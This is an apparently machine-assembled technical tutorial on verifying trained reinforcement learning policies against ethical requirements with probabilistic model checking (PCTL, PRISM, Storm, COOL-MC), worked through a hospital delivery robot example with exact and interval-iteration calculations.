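# Verifying that a learned reinforcement learning policy satisfies an ethical property

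## Policies, environment models and what verification asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time and produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Verifying a policy means establishing whether it meets a stated requirement, with a guarantee whose strength and assumptions are explicit. The requirement may be ethical, for instance that a hospital robot must never enter a private room uninvited.

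The policy is now usually a neural network that takes the state as a list of numbers and outputs one number per action. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes small networks in which the agent takes the action with the largest output. Many training algorithms instead produce a network whose outputs are probabilities, say 0.7 for one action and 0.3 for another. Under greedy execution, the agent always takes the most probable action. Under sampled execution, it draws an action according to the probabilities, so it may act differently on two visits to the same state. In both cases the policy is encoded in many numerical weights, and an engineer cannot find a rule about private rooms by reading them.

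### Why training on reward gives no guarantee

Training usually aims to maximize the expected discounted return, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t]$. This is the sum of the rewards along a run, with later rewards shrunk by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step, averaged over all the runs the policy could produce. Because the return combines everything the agent does into one number, rewards for other behavior can outweigh violations of a requirement about one particular kind of event.

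Sometimes the reward omits the ethical requirement. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) describes a drone that carries biohazardous material across a city to a hospital. The drone gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 at every other space, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. The designers also want the drone to keep away from a children's playground, where a spill would be especially harmful, but the reward doesn't include this requirement.

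A designer can add a penalty for violations to the reward, but Gross points out that this only trades violations off against progress and cannot enforce a bound on their probability. Suppose an agent loses 100 points for entering a private room, and a shortcut carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering it. The expected loss is a tenth of a point, so a reward-maximising agent takes the shortcut if the travel time it saves is worth more than that. A larger penalty raises the saving needed to justify the shortcut, but it still doesn't express a requirement such as "at most one run in a thousand".

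Training also leaves a gap between the learned policy and the optimal one. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that even the optimal policy under a violation penalty may break the constraint, and that a learned approximation may too, especially in situations unlike those it met in training. The paper also reports that if the penalty is large enough and some policy can satisfy the constraint, then compliant control inputs exist close to those the optimal policy selects. The selected inputs may still violate the constraint, and the paper uses this result to justify a separate controller that enforces it explicitly.

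An early test of how much this matters in practice was discouraging. In 2021, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote down 42 properties that characterise safe behaviour in 31 Atari games and tested the best agents then available against them. The agents scored well at the games, which was all they had been trained to do, but they violated most of the properties.

One response is to state an agent's norms separately from its mission, as Makarova and Abbas (2025) do in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their home-care robot example, the reward encodes the mission, which is to remind the person to take her medication, help her in and out of the shower, make breakfast, and do it all quickly. The norms, which cover such things as respect for private spaces and the expected order of a morning routine, are written as logical statements. This separation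 matters for verification because nobody can check a requirement that exists only as a few points in a reward function.

### The environment model and the hospital robot

Whether a robot enters a ward depends on more than its policy. It also depends on where the corridors lead and how often the wheels slip. An environment model supplies this part, and the usual form is a Markov decision process. Following Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial on the model-checking program Storm, it consists of

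- a finite set of states $S$, with an initial state $s_0$;
- a finite set of actions, not all of them available in every state;
- transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$, the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- labels, which mark the states where some basic fact holds, such as "this is a private ward".

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Training also needs a reward function, but verifying a requirement like the one about private rooms does not.

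A small example will help compare methods. A hospital delivery robot begins at "start" and has to reach the pharmacy. It can choose "short", which takes it to "door", beside a private ward, or "long", which takes it to "bypass", well away from the ward. After that, the robot keeps going and has no more choices.

| State | Action | Next state, with probability |
|---|---|---|
| start | short | door 1 |
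| start | long | bypass 1 |
| door | keep going | pharmacy 0.90, ward 0.02, door 0.08 |
| bypass | keep going | pharmacy 0.95, bypass 0.05 |
| ward | none | the run ends |
| pharmacy | none | the run ends |

The 0.08 and the 0.05 are the chances that the robot fails to move in a given step and tries again from the same place. The ward is the only forbidden state, meaning that its label marks it as one the agent must not enter. "Door" is not forbidden, but a robot standing there is one step from a violation. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes the general point that a state can satisfy every constraint now and still lead to a violation later under the current policy.

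At "start", the robot's trained policy assigns probability 0.99 to "long" and 0.01 to "short". Under greedy execution, the robot would always take the long way. This example uses sampled execution, so about one delivery in a hundred goes past the ward door.

Now put the policy and the environment model together. Before anyone has fixed a policy, the question "how probable is it that the robot enters the ward?" has no answer, since it depends on what the robot chooses. Once the policy makes every choice, only chance is left, and what remains is called the induced Markov chain. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the rule for building it when the policy is probabilistic:

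$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s,a,s').$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. Each term in the sum is this probability times the probability that the action leads to $s'$. For the hospital robot, the chain moves from "start" to "door" with probability 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and to "bypass" with probability 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The later rows of the table stay the same because they involve no choice. Greedy execution would give a different chain that never reaches "door".

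This only requires querying the network for its action probabilities in each reachable state, without inspecting its internals. The rule assumes a policy without memory, one whose action depends only on the current state. Gross and Spieker list this assumption among the limits of their method.

### The question itself

Verification takes three inputs: a trained policy $\pi$, an environment model $M$, and a property $\varphi$, which is the requirement in a formal language such as PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). It asks whether the induced Markov chain satisfies the property, in symbols

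$$M^\pi \models \varphi.$$

For the hospital robot, $\varphi$ might be "the probability of ever entering the ward is at most 0.001". Verification compares this threshold with the violation probability, the chance that one run from the start enters a forbidden state. The verdict applies only to the combination of policy, environment model and property that was checked, so it no longer applies if someone retrains the robot, moves the pharmacy or tightens the threshold.

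This question is easily confused with one about the environment alone. Standard probabilistic model checking, as Volk and colleagues explain, tests whether every policy meets the bound or whether at least one does. The result is useful to someone still looking for a policy but can mislead someone who already has one. Gross and Spieker trained an agent on a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken tries to cross a busy road. A check of the whole environment returned a probability of 1.0 for reaching the other side, but the trained agent got across with probability 0.7. Similarly, the hospital permits a policy that never goes near the ward, but the robot follows a different policy.

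*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise verification, which checks whether the network can select an unsafe action in a given state or a small region around it, from multi-step verification, which examines what can happen over a whole run. Tools for step-wise checks are more mature, and they suit a requirement such as "never drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead". They would detect little wrong at "start", where neither action leads into the ward, because the problem arises only two steps into the run. A policy also influences which states it will face later, so small errors can compound over a long run even when each decision passes a step-wise check. Multi-step verification requires a model of the environment, and the analysis grows with the size of that model.

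### What verification is not

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for making reinforcement learning safer into three groups: shaping the reward, adding a separate cost that constrains the learner, and blocking unsafe actions at run time. All three change how the agent behaves, whereas verification checks whether an existing policy satisfies the ethical property without changing the policy.

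Constrained training looks closest to verification because it also starts from an explicit limit. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the standard problem as maximising the return $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi) \le d$, where $J_C$ is the expected discounted sum of some cost and $d$ is the limit. A common solution method combines the return and the constraint into one objective, $J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, and alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the weight $\lambda$, which tends to rise while the policy exceeds the limit. In related work on machine ethics, Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used a theorem prover during training to decide whether an action broke a norm, and punished the learner when it did.

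But the constraint in such a problem usually doesn't limit the violation probability. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas stress that the probability of reaching a state is undiscounted, whereas the cost in a constrained problem is discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, entering the ward at step 100 counts only about 0.37 times as much as entering it at once, though the delay doesn't make the entry less serious for the patient inside. Even if the constraint limits the right quantity, alternating updates do not certify the network at which training stops, so that network still needs to be checked.

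A shield sits between the policy and the environment while the agent runs, and blocks or replaces actions that a model of the environment classes as unsafe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) to enforce a temporal-logic specification during and after learning. In one experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses a slippery grid containing lava. The shield computes the risk of every action in every state and masks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, set at 0.01 in some runs and 0.001 in others. For the hospital robot, a shield could remove "short" from the options at "start". A major advantage is that this would work whatever the policy had learned.

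A shield that weighs each choice separately may allow too much total risk. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a risky action brings disaster with probability 0.1 each time, and the requirement allows a total of 0.1. Taking the action once is acceptable, but taking it twice brings the total to 0.19, and such a shield may let both through. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can in general guarantee such a bound and also leave every safe policy alone. Some shields do guarantee the bound, but they interfere with some policies that were already safe. All shields, like verification, depend on the environment model being right. Once a shield is in place, the policy and the shield together determine what is done in the hospital, so a verdict on the policy alone does not cover the system in use.

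Average reward is the most common measure of a policy, but it is the least relevant to whether the policy satisfies an ethical property. A hundred test deliveries would include, on average, one trip past the ward door, and most such trips end at the pharmacy like all the others, so they would barely affect the average. Gross reports an experiment in which a policy performed well without complying. A language model wrote and edited the policy's weights directly instead of training them. One round of edits made the network agree with the optimal actions in 98.4% of the states in a dataset but broke a safety requirement about fuel reserves. Model checking detected the violation, and a further edit repaired it.

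Probabilistic model checking computes the probability of the property over all runs of the induced Markov chain, up to a small numerical error. Statistical verification draws independent runs and bounds the probability at a stated level of confidence. Falsification searches for a single run that violates the property. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that falsification is good at finding faults but gives a weaker assurance than a proof.

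## Writing an ethical requirement as a property that can be checked

An environment model contains only states, actions and probabilities, so a rule such as "never enter a private room uninvited" cannot be checked against it directly. Someone first has to decide which states of the model break the rule, and then write a formula about those states. Choices made in either step can change whether the policy is found to satisfy the rule.

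### Deciding which states are forbidden

In *Property Specification*, part of the manual for the widely used model-checking program PRISM, a label names all the states that meet some condition on the model's variables. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) uses a smaller unit, a yes-or-no variable paired with the value it must not take.

Moral rules are rarely stated in terms of the variables a model has. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) uses a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the agent must not eat ghosts. The agent's data contain the positions of the characters and five possible moves, but no variable for eating. The researchers therefore added rules of the form "in context c, x counts as y". Moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is in its frightened,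 edible state and is within one cell of the square to the north. The ghost may well move away before Pac-Man arrives, but the researchers deliberately chose a cautious reading, in which any move that could reasonably lead to a violation counts as one.

The hospital faces the same choice. If it reads the rule cautiously, it also labels "door" as forbidden, since a robot there may drift into the ward. The policy goes to "door" in one in a hundred deliveries, so the violation probability is 0.01, ten times the permitted 0.001. If the hospital forbids only the ward, the violation probability is about 0.0002 and the same policy passes.

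### The parts of PCTL that matter here

PCTL has two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false in a single state, such as "the robot is in the ward". A path formula is true or false of a whole run, such as "the robot is in the ward at some point". The operator P turns a path formula into a state formula, which is true in a state if the probability that a run starting there satisfies the path formula is within the stated bound. These are the operators in PRISM's notation, where an exclamation mark means "not".

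| Operator | Formula about the robot | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| next (X) | `P<=0.05 [ X "ward" ]` | The chance of being in the ward after one step is at most 0.05 |
| eventually (F) | `P<=0.001 [ F "ward" ]` | The chance of ever entering the ward is at most 0.001 |
| always (G) | `P>=0.999 [ G !"ward" ]` | The chance of staying out of the ward for the whole run is at least 0.999 |
| until (U) | `P>=0.99 [ !"ward" U "pharmacy" ]` | The chance of reaching the pharmacy without entering the ward on the way is at least 0.99 |
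| eventually, step-bounded | `P<=0.0005 [ F<=2 "ward" ]` | The chance of entering the ward within two steps is at most 0.0005 |

The "eventually" and "always" formulas express the same requirement, because a run either enters the ward at some point or stays out throughout. The "until" formula also requires the robot to reach the pharmacy, so a robot that never leaves "start" satisfies the "always" formula but fails the "until" formula.

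The probability of entering the ward depends on the step bound. Within two steps, the robot enters the ward with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Without a step bound, the probability is slightly higher, because a robot that fails to move away from the door is exposed to the same risk again. Within one step, the probability is zero under any policy, so a check with that bound can't distinguish a safe policy from an unsafe one. Replacing the threshold with a question mark, as in `P=? [ F "ward" ]`, makes the program return the probability itself.

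A path formula can also contain state formulas. For example, `P>=1 [ G ("door" => P<=0.05 [ F "ward" ]) ]` requires that, whenever the robot is at the door, its chance of eventually reaching the ward from there is at most 0.05.

With these parts, an engineer can write ethical requirements that forbid a state or a path, limit the expected penalty, or compare groups of people.

### Forbidden states and forbidden paths

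The simplest case is a forbidden state, as in `P<=0.001 [ F "ward" ]`. One visit breaks the rule for that run, however quickly the robot leaves. Other rules allow a system to pass through a problematic state if it can recover. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes "ethics-critical" states, where the behaviour may be unacceptable but corrective actions lead back to acceptable conduct, from states where recovery is impossible. For a robot that crosses the threshold and backs out, the formula would be `P>=1 [ G ("threshold" => P>=0.99 [ F<=3 "corridor" ]) ]`. This allows three steps for the correction, and the hospital has to decide whether that is acceptable for patients.

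A forbidden path concerns order. Entering the ward isn't wrong in itself, only before the patient has agreed. The natural formula uses PRISM's "weak until", written W, which doesn't require the second condition ever to come true:

`P>=0.999 [ !"ward" W "consent" ]`

With the ordinary "until", the robot would fail whenever the patient didn't answer, even if it waited politely outside.

Gross used an "until" formula to check six networks that control a simulated taxi, all of which completed two jobs with probability 1. The formula required that the taxi never carry a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel before finishing both jobs. Four networks satisfied it, and the other two satisfied it with probability 0.

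An "until" formula places no limit on what happens after its second condition becomes true. When Gross tested the same six networks on a third job, two of them completed it with probability 0, which the two-job property could not reveal. Likewise, after one "yes", the robot could enter the ward every night for a year without violating the consent formula.

### Remembering whether consent was given

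The five-state hospital model can't express the consent rule because "door" is the same state before and after the patient agrees. To fix this, each state becomes a pair made up of a location and a consent flag. The rule then limits the probability of reaching a forbidden state, in which the robot is in the ward without consent: `P<=0.001 [ F ("ward" & !"consent") ]`.

Suppose the patient can agree only while the robot waits at the door. Recording consent with the flag then increases the number of states in the model from five to eight. Five locations and two flag values make ten pairs, but two cannot occur because the robot is never at "start" or "bypass" with consent already given.

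The "until" operators can sometimes replace a flag that records consent. If some state marks the moment the patient agrees, the checker doesn't need a flag afterwards, unless the patient can withdraw consent. The policy also needs the flag if it is meant to act differently once the patient has agreed, since it has no memory. If an engineer adds the flag to the model only after training, the network will have no input for it. The check is still valid, but the robot it checks will behave the same way whether or not the patient has agreed.

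The number of states can grow quickly as factors are added to a model. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021) describe a state as an assignment of values to a list of factors, so each new yes-or-no factor can double the number of states. A model with five locations and a separate flag for each of 10 patients has up to 5,120 states. With 20 patients, the limit is more than five million. Consent that lapses after half an hour needs a counter instead of a flag, and a counter in minutes can multiply the number of states by 31. These are upper limits, since some combinations never occur, but actual models do grow this way. In Gross's taxi model, counting up to three completed jobs instead of two raised the number of states from 8,560 to 16,496.

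### Limits on expected penalty

Sometimes a designer prefers to assign each kind of misconduct a penalty and limit the average total per run. PRISM's R operator expresses this as `R{"penalty"}<=0.001 [ C ]`, where `C` is the total over the whole run. The model has to count the penalty once, on arrival in the ward. The end of a run in the ward is usually modeled as a state that repeats forever, so a penalty on every step there would add up to infinity.

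If the penalty for entering the ward is 1, the robot's expected penalty equals its violation probability, about 0.0002, because a run can enter the ward at most once. The policy passes this check but fails an absolute prohibition, `A [ G !"ward" ]`, where A means "on every possible run", because a run can go from start to door to ward.

A policy can pass the penalty limit and fail the prohibition because any tolerance above zero permits violations that are rare enough. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the permitted probability to 0.00001, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero, so a policy that picks its actions at random can still pass the limit by choosing "short" rarely enough.

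Averages also don't show how violations are distributed across runs. In a model where the robot could enter the ward repeatedly, ten entries in one run out of a thousand would give the same expected penalty as one entry in each of ten runs. The violation probability would be 0.001 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

### Comparing groups of people

Suppose the hospital has two wings and wants the robot to intrude on patients about as rarely in one as in the other. A PCTL formula can limit the probability of intrusion in each wing, but it can't compare the two probabilities. *HyperPCTL* (2018) points out that PCTL cannot connect the probabilities of reaching certain states in independent executions. It proposes a logic that can also refer to several starting states in one formula.

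A simpler check is enough for a policy that is already trained. The engineer runs `P=? [ F "ward" ]` twice, once from each wing's starting state, and applies a rule to the two probabilities. PRISM can evaluate a query from a chosen state and do arithmetic on the results, so the comparison fits in one expression.

The rule needs as much thought as the queries. Probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0006 would pass a rule that allows a gap of 0.0005 but fail a rule that neither wing may face more than twice the risk of the other. Nashed and colleagues limit the gap in their version of John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose as if they didn't know their own circumstances. Their principle requires the value the agent gets from its policy to be within a tolerance of the value to another person whose situation differs only in the circumstances behind the veil.

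Comparisons become much harder to check when the policy isn't fixed. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduced a logic that also quantifies over the possible policies. Checking its formulas is undecidable in general, but the paper gives methods for proving and refuting formulas in a useful part of the logic.

### A moral principle as a test of a policy

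In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) give these requirements a common form by defining a moral principle as a function $\rho : \Pi \to \mathbb{B}$, where $\Pi$ is the set of policies and $\mathbb{B}$ is the set {true, false}. The function takes a whole policy and returns whether it is moral, given an ethical context such as a list of forbidden states. They use it in planning to search for the policy that does the task best among those for which $\rho(\pi)$ is true. The same function can also test a policy obtained another way, such as a trained network.

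Their version of divine command theory, on which an action is wrong if a divine entity forbids it, needs only a set $F$ of forbidden states:

$$\rho_F(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s \in S,\, f \in F} \big(T(s, \pi(s), f) = 0\big).$$

Here $T(s,a,f)$ is the environment model's transition probability $P(s,a,f)$, and the large wedge means "and". The policy is moral if, in every state, its chosen action has no chance of leading to a forbidden state. The npm page for *morality*, the software library for this work, includes an example in which the programmer supplies divine command theory as a list of three state numbers. This may look like a caricature, and Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein themselves call their frameworks simplified.

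Their second framework follows W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which can conflict and outweigh one another. Its context consists of a set of duties $\Delta$, a penalty $\phi(\delta,s)$ for neglecting duty $\delta$ in state $s$, and a tolerance $\tau$. The policy is moral if

$$\sum_{s \in S} d(s)\, J^\pi(s) \le \tau,$$

where $d(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The expected total penalty from $s$ onwards is

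$$J^\pi(s) = \sum_{s' \in S} T(s, \pi(s), s')\Big[\sum_{\delta \in \Delta_{s'}} \phi(\delta, s') + J^\pi(s')\Big],$$

with $\Delta_{s'}$ the duties neglected in state $s'$. A third framework, for virtue ethics, approves a policy if each of its actions matches one that a moral exemplar took in the same state.

In the driving simulations, divine command theory forbade high speed on any road and normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. On three trips, the policy that obeyed it had a value 21% to 28% lower than the best unconstrained policy. Under prima facie duties with the largest tolerance, the loss was 7% to 19%. That tolerance let the car save time on the first road, where it sometimes drove at high speed in light pedestrian traffic and drove at normal speed in heavy traffic, both of which divine command theory forbids. A single tolerance covers all the duties combined, so a car that is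 never needlessly slow can use more of it on careless driving.

A user study combined the two kinds of requirement. Seven planning and robotics experts had to program a car that could commit certain lesser faults at most once in expectation, but could never drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. Using prima facie duties, every expert produced an optimal policy with exactly one violation, which the requirement allowed. Most policies made by editing the reward function did not achieve this. The study is good evidence that the method helps people design policies. The method is weaker as a test of whether an arbitrary policy never does something forbidden, because it still relies on a finite penalty. The violation counts also came from ten simulated runs per policy, which is too few to distinguish a policy that never commits a violation from one that rarely does.

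Writing an ethical requirement as a yes-or-no function also requires choosing a moral theory first. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) instead weighs several theories within one Markov decision process and tests this approach on the case of stealing insulin for someone who needs it.

### Every state, or only the states a run can reach

The prohibition $\rho_F$ covers every state in $S$, including states that the policy never visits. In the hospital robot example, the only action at "door" leads into the ward with probability 0.02, so every policy fails, even one that always takes the long way and never reaches the door.

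The constraint that Svegliato and colleagues actually solve is different. For all states, actions and forbidden states it requires

$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu^s_a = 0,$$

where $\mu^s_a$ is the discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, counted from the starting distribution. If the agent never visits a state, this number is zero and the constraint holds there automatically. The proof sketch that links principle to constraint recovers the policy by dividing $\mu^s_a$ by the total visits to the state, and for an unvisited state this means dividing zero by zero. Each of their driving tasks begins in a single state, so unvisited states are to be expected.

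The penalty principle has a smaller mismatch of its own. Its definition adds up penalties without discounting, but the constraint uses discounted visits.

The table applies the tests to the hospital robot, with a penalty of 1 for entering the ward.

| Test | Greedy execution | Sampled execution |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition over all states | fails | fails |
| Prohibition weighted by visits | passes | fails |
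| Expected penalty at most 0.001 | passes | passes |
| Violation probability at most 0.001 | passes | passes |

Under greedy execution, the policy fails the version of the prohibition that covers every state but passes the version weighted by visits. The first version would suit a robot that staff might push to any spot and switch on, although it also counts a violation in a state where the policy has no choice of action. The second suits a robot that always begins at "start". Checkers that build only the reachable part of the induced chain, as Gross's does, give the second kind of verdict.

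A sensible compromise is to list the states in which the robot might actually start. PRISM accepts several initial states and returns "true" for a probability bound only if the bound holds from all of them. If the hospital expects someone to restart the robot at the door occasionally, it can add "door" to the list, and the greedy robot then fails the prohibition too.

### Labelling actions

Many moral rules forbid actions rather than states. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), a plan is permissible under deontology if and only if none of its actions is inherently bad. PCTL as described here attaches labels to states, so the model must record the last action in the state, which makes the model larger. Sometimes an existing state already identifies the action. A hospital that wants to forbid "short" can label "door", because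 "short" always leads to "door" and no other action does.

Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, use the categories of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to mark each action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Each state of their model is a triple with one action of each kind. Their algorithm first connects every state to every other, then replaces the transitions out of any state that contains an active forbidden action with a loop back to the same state. The result is a model of admissible conduct.

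This approach has been applied to an unmanned aircraft that taxis around obstacles and takes off. The checks used computation tree logic (CTL), a logic without probabilities in which A means "on every path" and E means "on some path". One of the six queries was whether some path leads to take-off. With 40 obstacles, each query took between 52 and 116 milliseconds.

The speed is encouraging, but the queries can't detect whether someone labelled an action wrongly. The algorithm takes the labels as input and removes the forbidden transitions before any query runs, so a query can only show what the labels leave possible. A path to take-off shows that an acceptable plan exists, but not that a trained policy follows it.

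Ghosh and Smith leave probabilities to future work, but they matter for a robot whose wheels slip. Under greedy execution, the hospital robot reaches the pharmacy with probability 1, so `P>=1 [ F "pharmacy" ]` is true, but the CTL formula `A [ F "pharmacy" ]` is false because the robot could fail to move at every attempt and stay at "bypass" forever.

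## Computing the probability of a violation exactly

Probabilistic model checking first builds the induced Markov chain by querying the policy state by state. It then computes the violation probability by solving a set of equations for the chance of reaching a forbidden state. PRISM and Storm are the standard programs for this second step. Storm, introduced in *A Storm is Coming* (2017), reads PRISM's modeling language and has a Python interface, which helps because most neural networks run in Python. COOL-MC connects trained policies to Storm, and most of the experiments below use it.

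The environment model comes first. This is the hospital in PRISM's language:

```
mdp
module robot
  // 0 start, 1 door, 2 bypass, 3 ward, 4 pharmacy
  s : [0..4] init 0;
  [short] s=0 -> 1:(s'=1);
  [long]  s=0 -> 1:(s'=2);
  [go]    s=1 -> 0.90:(s'=4) + 0.02:(s'=3) + 0.08:(s'=1);
  [go]    s=2 -> 0.95:(s'=4) + 0.05:(s'=2);
  [end]   s>=3 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "ward" = s=3;
label "pharmacy" = s=4;
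```

Each command names an action, gives the condition under which it is available, and lists the possible next states with their probabilities. The file does not describe the policy.

### Building the chain from the policy

Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, a study of bridge maintenance, gives the building procedure for a policy that picks one action per state. Gross and Spieker extend it to policies that output probabilities. In outline, the program

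1. puts the initial state on a list of states to visit;
2. takes a state from the list, feeds it to the network and reads off the action probabilities;
3. adds a transition to every next state that has a positive probability under those actions;
4. puts each new state on the list, unless the formula is already decided there;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty.

The procedure must end because the model has finitely many states. For the hospital robot under sampled execution, the first query returns 0.99 for "long" and 0.01 for "short", so the program adds "bypass" and "door". From "door" it adds the ward and the pharmacy. It doesn't need to continue from the ward, since a run that gets there has already broken the rule. The finished chain has all five states. Under greedy execution the program follows only "long", so the chain contains only "start", "bypass" and "pharmacy".

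A network's top-ranked action may also be unavailable in the current state. In that case, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order, as Gross explains in the study of networks whose weights a language model writes. The verdict therefore covers both the network and this rule. If the real robot's software stops the motors instead, the hospital is using a different policy from the one the checker examined.

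### Solving for the probability

We write $x_s$ for the probability of ever reaching the ward from state $s$, so the ward itself has $x_s = 1$. The program then finds the states with $x_s = 0$ by searching backwards from the ward along the transitions, which requires no arithmetic. "Door" leads to the ward and "start" leads to "door", so both may have a positive probability. The search never reaches "bypass" or "pharmacy", so their probability is exactly 0.

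For each remaining state, the probability is the average over its next states:

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\, x_{s'}.$$

At "door" this gives $x = 0.90 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 1 + 0.08\,x$, so $0.92\,x = 0.02$ and $x = 0.02/0.92 = 1/46$, or about 0.0217. At "start" the probability is 0.01 × 1/46 = 1/4,600, or about 0.000217.

The robot therefore stays within a tolerance of 0.001 but doesn't satisfy the requirement that it never enter the ward. At 20 deliveries a day, it would enter the ward about once every 230 days on average.

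Under greedy execution, the ward doesn't appear in the chain, so the violation probability is exactly 0. This result depends only on which transitions exist, not on how probable they are. If the hospital discovers that robots at the door drift into the ward with probability 0.05 instead of 0.02, the figure of 1 in 4,600 is wrong but the greedy result still holds. If it discovers a side door between the bypass and the ward that is missing from the model, neither result can be trusted.

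### Numerical error

Real chains have thousands of unknowns, and most checkers approximate the solution by value iteration. They set every unknown to 0, apply the equations, put the results back in, and repeat. The values at "door" go 0, 0.02, 0.0216, 0.021728 and so on, approaching 1/46 from below.

Knowing when to stop value iteration is hard because a value can change slowly while it is still far from the answer. A common rule is to stop once no value changes by more than a small threshold, such as 0.000001. Suppose the door mechanism almost always jams, so that in each step the robot stays put with probability 0.999999 and otherwise goes to the ward or the pharmacy with equal probability. The true probability of ending in the ward is 0.5, but the first round of value iteration raises the estimate only from 0 to 0.0000005. A checker using this threshold would stop there and report a probability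 close to zero.

According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody had a reliable stopping rule even for reachability until a few years earlier, and tools gave best-effort results with no guarantee. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that checkers such as PRISM presented the result of a simple stopping rule as the definitive probability.

The remedy is to approach the answer from above as well. Interval iteration keeps a lower bound that starts at 0 and an upper bound that starts at 1, and stops when the two are close enough. For "door" it gives:

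| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.0216 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.021728 | 0.02224 |

After two rounds, the probability at "door" is at most 0.028, so the probability at "start" is at most 0.00028. This shows that the robot meets the limit of 0.001, although the exact value is still unknown.

The graph search matters here too, because the pharmacy's equation is $x = x$, which any number satisfies. If the program hadn't already fixed the pharmacy at 0, its upper bound would stay at 1, and so would the upper bound for "door". *Optimistic Value Iteration* notes that interval iteration needs the model in a form where the equations have a single solution.

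Later methods are designed to compute sound bounds with less computation. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that its variant of value iteration was a reasonable alternative to interval iteration on a large set of benchmarks. Optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration first, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and checks it. This is often quick, but it may take many guesses on difficult models.

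When a model checker computes a lower and an upper bound on a probability, *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) has it return "true" only if every value between the bounds meets the threshold. If some values do and others don't, it should return "unknown".

Rounding is a separate source of error, because computers normally store a number such as 0.02 only approximately. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes how Storm can calculate with fractions instead, which would give the hospital's answer as exactly 1/4600. The fractions can grow very long, which makes ordinary value iteration inefficient, so Storm uses other solution methods.

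These errors rarely matter when the probability is far from the threshold. Gross allowed a margin of 0.0001 for Storm's numerical error, and the hospital robot would meet the limit of 0.001 even if its result were off by that much. For a "never" requirement, any error could matter, because a printed 0.0 could be a rounded 0.00001. The hospital should therefore ask for the graph search, which determines without rounding whether the probability is exactly zero.

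### Greedy and sampled execution can give opposite verdicts

Gross and Spieker tested how much the mode of execution matters. They trained agents in three small games with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that produces a probability for each action, and checked each agent under both greedy and sampled execution.

| Game and query | Greedy: result, states, time | Sampled: result, states, time |
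|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0; 8,192; 146 s | 1.0; 40,960; 1,313 s |
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.7; 123; 2.5 s | 0.7; 496; 11 s |
| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 0.84; 625; 1.5 s | 0.84; 15,625; 1,325 s |

In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. The agent never collides with them if it always takes its most probable action, but it is certain to collide eventually if it samples its actions. An earlier version of COOL-MC handled policies with action probabilities by always taking the most probable action, so it would have reported a collision probability of zero even if the agent was meant to sample its actions in use.

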